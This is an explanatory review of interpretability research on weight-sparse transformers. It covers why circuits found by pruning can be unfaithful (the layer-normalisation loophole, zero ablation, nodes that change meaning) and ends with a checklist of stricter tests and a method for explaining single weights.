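Drori (2026) tested the pruning method in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication carried out in Anthropic's Fellows Program. The models were two-layer transformers trained on two billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories. One was dense. The other three were wider, and 1 in 64, 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 of their weights were nonzero. There were three tasks:

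- continue "when mia was at the park," with "she", or with "he" after a male name;
- continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", which refers to the first name;
- end a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The models had between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights, so the comparison is less tightly controlled than the original comparison.

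The circuits also looked readable. In one, an attention head attends mostly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is, and passes on a signal for that name's gender. Without Drori's further tests, the replication would have counted as a success for both the training method and the circuits.

### Four signs that the circuits were wrong

Drori first ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The model would not have learned this rule from stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the target word a typical probability above 95%. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is some evidence that the search responds to what the model has learned. But because 30 nodes are enough for an arbitrary gender-based rule,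 finding a circuit of that size for a similar real task would be little evidence that the model uses it.

The pruned circuit for the ordinary pronoun task also lacked an attention pattern found in the full model, where the relevant head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contained none of the query and key nodes that produce this pattern, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes were strongly active on names and almost inactive on other tokens. Studying only the circuit would not reveal that the full model locates the name.

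Some nodes changed their meaning when the search deleted others. Drori gives three examples.

| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| first layer, node 1651 | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| attention output, node 244 | at the last token, positive only if the first name is female | at the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| MLP output, node 1455 | negative on questions, near zero otherwise | does not separate questions from statements |

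The change in node 1651 may be the least serious. If the node is near zero for the other gender in both the circuit and the full model, it still distinguishes male from female names, and only its baseline has changed. The other two nodes have a function in the circuit that they do not have in the full model, so a description of the circuit would be false for the full model.

The last test used different kinds of prompts from the search. For the task with two names, the search used only prompts where the names differed in gender. Two rules work equally well on those prompts, but only one also works when both names have the same gender.

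| Prompt | Right answer | Gender of the first name | Opposite gender to the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged … | him | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged … | him | him | her |

The full model, with a width of 3,072, answered 89% of mixed-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts correctly. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 circuits that reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right answer a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, as a circuit that relies only on the second name would. Other runs with the same settings found circuits that behaved quite differently.

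Drori concludes that the full model must use the first name. It clearly does to a large extent, but its accuracy is lower on same-gender prompts, so the second name may also have some influence. The faulty circuits could then be a real but minor part of the model's computation. They would still be bad explanations, because they predict failure on prompts that the model usually gets right.

### The layer-normalisation loophole

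Drori identified one way for a small circuit to reach a low loss too easily. Deleting nodes reduces the magnitude of the residual stream, so the layer normalisation before the final prediction amplifies what is left.

In the example below, 20 nodes of the full model each write 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the other nodes write at right angles to that direction. The circuit keeps two of the 20 and none of the others. Normalisation scales the total length to 1.

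| | Right direction | Everything else | Total length | Right direction after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 24 | 26 | 0.38 |
| Circuit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Circuit with frozen scale | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The circuit writes a tenth as much as the full model in the right direction but ends up with a stronger signal after normalisation. Freezing the scale, which means dividing by the full model's length of 26, shows how little the two nodes contribute. Drori did this by running the full model on each batch, saving the scale at every normalisation step, and using those scales in the pruned model.

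Freezing the scales made circuits much larger at a given loss, so the loophole had accounted for much of their small size. On same-gender prompts, circuits found with frozen scales generalised better than before in the model of width 3,072. They generalised worse in the model of width 1,024, which surprised Drori. One possible reason is that Drori tuned the search settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice would have affected every run. Either way, freezing the scales is not enough to make the circuits faithful.

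In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) closed the same loophole in image classifiers by preventing the normalisation from dividing by less than the full model's scale. Without this limit, the circuits of pruned models looked smaller than they should have, so the loophole can distort comparisons between models as well as the size of a single circuit.

### Setting deleted nodes to zero or to their average

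Gao and colleagues fixed deleted nodes at their average activations (mean ablation), while Drori's replication set them to zero (zero ablation). Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss, so Drori used it for the rest of the project.

If a node's activation always lies between 4 and 6 and averages 5, setting it to 5 removes only the variation. Setting it to 0 also removes a constant that later nodes may depend on, which can move them far outside their normal range. Setting nodes to 0 therefore gives the search another way to change the computation, which may partly explain why the circuits were smaller.

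Drori writes that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but that they would have had about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Mean ablation may not always give larger circuits, since a commenter on the post reports that it usually gave smaller ones in their experiments.

All four failures therefore come from zero-ablated circuits in two-layer models, and Drori did not test the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. Their bracket circuit has better support than most, because it predicted mistakes that the full model also made. But the problem can in principle occur with mean ablation too, as the example with nodes A, B and C shows.

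Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation can put a model in an unnatural state, but argue that this should hurt performance much more often than it helps. Their argument is reasonable for deletions chosen at random, but a search that compares many sets of deletions will favour the rare ones that help.

Drori concludes that the results show the pruning algorithm is flawed, but provide little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. The next step would be to find a pruning method that gives faithful circuits and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

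### Stricter tests for deleted nodes

If a circuit is complete, the nodes outside it should not matter, whatever their values. Deleting all of them at once tests only one combination of values. Three stricter tests use other combinations, and the table shows their results for the circuit that contains only B in the earlier example.

| What happens to nodes A and C | Loss of circuit B |
|---|---|
| both deleted | 0.13 |
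| each deleted or kept at random | 0.24 on average |
| each given its value from a random other prompt | 0.60 on average |
| the most harmful choice (A deleted, C kept) | 0.69 |

The circuit looks perfect only in the first test. A circuit with all three nodes would have a loss of 0.13 in every test, because no nodes would be left to delete.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used random and worst-case deletions to train a decomposition of a four-layer language model. They split the weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces and trained another network to estimate which pieces matter for each token. On average, 205 pieces mattered per token. The model's output should then stay the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or fully removed. If two pieces cancel each other, so that removing both is harmless but removing only one is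 not, both count as important.

An optimiser repeatedly adjusted how much of each piece to remove, searching for the most harmful combination. The table shows the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's, which is zero when the two are identical.

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

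Even a decomposition trained on this kind of test fails it when the optimiser takes enough steps. Bushnaq and colleagues describe such a decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160, though they do not think complete robustness is necessarily desirable. A commenter on Drori's post explains that an unrestricted optimiser can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, and recommends making the optimiser choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of prompts. A report of such a test therefore has to state how many steps the optimiser took and what it was allowed to change.

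Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests an explanation by replacing nodes' values instead of deleting nodes. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its value with any value it has on other inputs must not harm performance. Swapping two values of a node that have the same meaning under the explanation must not harm performance either. For example, if a researcher says that a node means "inside a list" whenever its value is above 1, then 1.5 and 3 should be interchangeable.

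Gao and colleagues say their circuits do not fully meet this standard. Early results suggested that the requirement about irrelevant nodes was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and the circuits met the requirement about equal meanings on only some tasks. Drori considers causal scrubbing promising but possibly too strict.

As a simpler check, Drori also ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was deleted on its own, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. However, many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects they mainly keep activations in their usual range, so leaving them out may not be a serious error.

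### An ordered checklist

These tests catch different failures, and some of them work only if the researcher prepares for them before the search. A practical order is:

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Train the circuit to match the full model's own answers, not the correct ones. | The circuit corrects mistakes that the model makes. |
| 2. Set aside prompts on which rival rules give different answers. | Without them, step 6 cannot tell the rules apart. |
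| 3. Freeze or limit the normalisation scales during the search. | A weak signal becomes strong because little else is left. |
| 4. Run the same search on a nonsense task, and on a copy of the model with random weights. | The search builds solutions that the model never learned. |
| 5. Repeat the search with many random starts and measure how much the circuits overlap. | One of several possible circuits passes for the only one. |
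| 6. Compare the circuit with the full model on the prompts set aside. | The circuit follows a rule that the model does not use. |
| 7. Compare every node's activations and every head's attention before and after pruning. | Nodes change their meaning, or a needed attention pattern disappears. |
| 8. Restore deleted nodes at random, then in the most harmful combination. | Deleted nodes cancel each other or cancel part of the circuit. |
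| 9. Swap in values from other inputs, as in causal scrubbing. | The circuit depends on deleted nodes staying at a fixed value, or on differences in strength that the explanation ignores. |

The nonsense task is one of the easiest of these tests to run, and it provides a baseline for circuit size. If a real task needs 10 nodes and several nonsense tasks need about 30, the real circuit reflects something the model learned, although it may still be incomplete. If the real task also needs about 30, the size of its circuit is not evidence that the model learned anything specific to that task.

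The result of comparing circuits in step 5 can depend on which parts are compared and how tied scores are handled. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from dense and weight-sparse transformers trained to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The ten highest-scoring attention heads of a dense and a sparse model overlapped heavily, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. Anyone who reports that two circuits are "the same" therefore needs to specify both choices.

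Zhang's study shows how much such precautions can matter. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, retrained the rest, and searched for the circuit behind each of 100 classes. The search matched each model's own decisions and limited the normalisation scales, and Zhang compared only circuits that reproduced their models equally well. Compared with the dense model's circuits, those in the 70% and 90% pruned models had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively. But the dense model's circuits contained 15% of all nodes, and the sparse models' circuits contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more, so they had fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

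Zhang's result strengthens the case for reporting nodes as well as edges. It does not overturn Gao and colleagues' result, because Zhang pruned an already trained image classifier and did so much less severely than they did.

Zhang also tested whether the circuits contained the weights each class depends on. In a classifier pruned without retraining, restoring the weights removed from a class's circuit reversed most of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere helped far less. This is good evidence because the test changes weights in the model instead of evaluating the circuit on its own.

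Other ways of finding circuits need similar checks. Drori expects attribution graphs, which trace how much each feature contributes to an output, to be more faithful because the method that builds them does not directly minimise the task loss. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small logical model whose true computation was known, the transcoders often used for such graphs could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour. Draye and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders in their analysis of sparse attention, so the shorter paths they found need to be checked for the same problem.

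### Explaining one weight at a time

In a July 2026 study, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim take a single nonzero weight in an MLP layer and ask which inputs it matters for, using text that resembles the model's whole training distribution. This method doesn't require choosing a task or searching for a circuit.

1. Run the model normally and with the weight set to zero, and measure how much the prediction changes at every token.
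2. Collect the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Show these to a language model (Gemini 3 Flash), which writes 100 short Python functions. Each function is a guess about where the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".
4. Score every function and keep the best.

To score a function, they delete the weight everywhere except where the function says it matters. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that this restores. They then do the reverse, keeping the weight only where the function says it does not matter, and call the share restored the inverse. The score is

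score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose deleting a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it at the chosen positions leaves an increase of only 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it at all the other positions leaves an increase of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A function may select at most half of all positions, so one that selects positions at random scores about 0.5 at best.

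The best of 100 guessed functions could fit one text by luck, so the researchers tested each chosen function on new text. Their strictest rule required a reliably high average score over ten new samples. They compared two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues and one from Drori, with two dense models. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | One new text | Ten new texts |
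|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The gap between sparse and dense models widened as the test became stricter. The earlier conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported rates of 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which match the column for one new text. The current abstract reports 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. The results for ten new texts are the safest to use. Replacing Gemini with other language models changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

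Weights with large effects were easier to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test. Dense models have very few weights with effects that large, because they spread their computation over many more weights. So part of the gap between sparse and dense models may come from how easy the effects are to measure rather than how clear the weights' roles are.

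Some of the descriptions add detail that neuron activations don't show. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems simply to detect verbs of speech. Among its 20 most influential incoming weights, some respond to verbs such as "said" and "whispered", some suppress the neuron on verbs of thought such as "believed", and others respond to punctuation.

However, most descriptions test only a single token, and none tracks a state such as being inside an open string. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function of the current token alone scored −0.98, while a function that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. Weights with more complex roles may therefore fail only because these descriptions are too simple to capture them.

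Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count zeros when they say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, and zeros make up about 98% to 99% of all weights. Of the weights that have an effect, 85% to 90% failed the strictest test.

This approach mostly avoids the problem with pruning. It removes one weight from an otherwise intact network, so there is no search for deletions that happen to cancel, and the normalisation scales hardly change. Testing on varied new text guards against descriptions that work only on a narrow set of prompts. The 100 guesses are still a search, but this test controls for that.

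It has the opposite weakness with redundancy. If either of two weights is enough to do the same job, deleting one changes little, so both can look unimportant. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes or how it works with other weights. A set of well-described weights is therefore not yet a circuit, and any circuit assembled from them would need the tests above.

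The descriptions could still help check circuits found by pruning. If a circuit uses a weight to carry a name's gender, deleting that weight from the full model should mainly affect text where gender matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied one of Drori's sparse models, so researchers could start with the circuits from that model whose nodes changed meaning.
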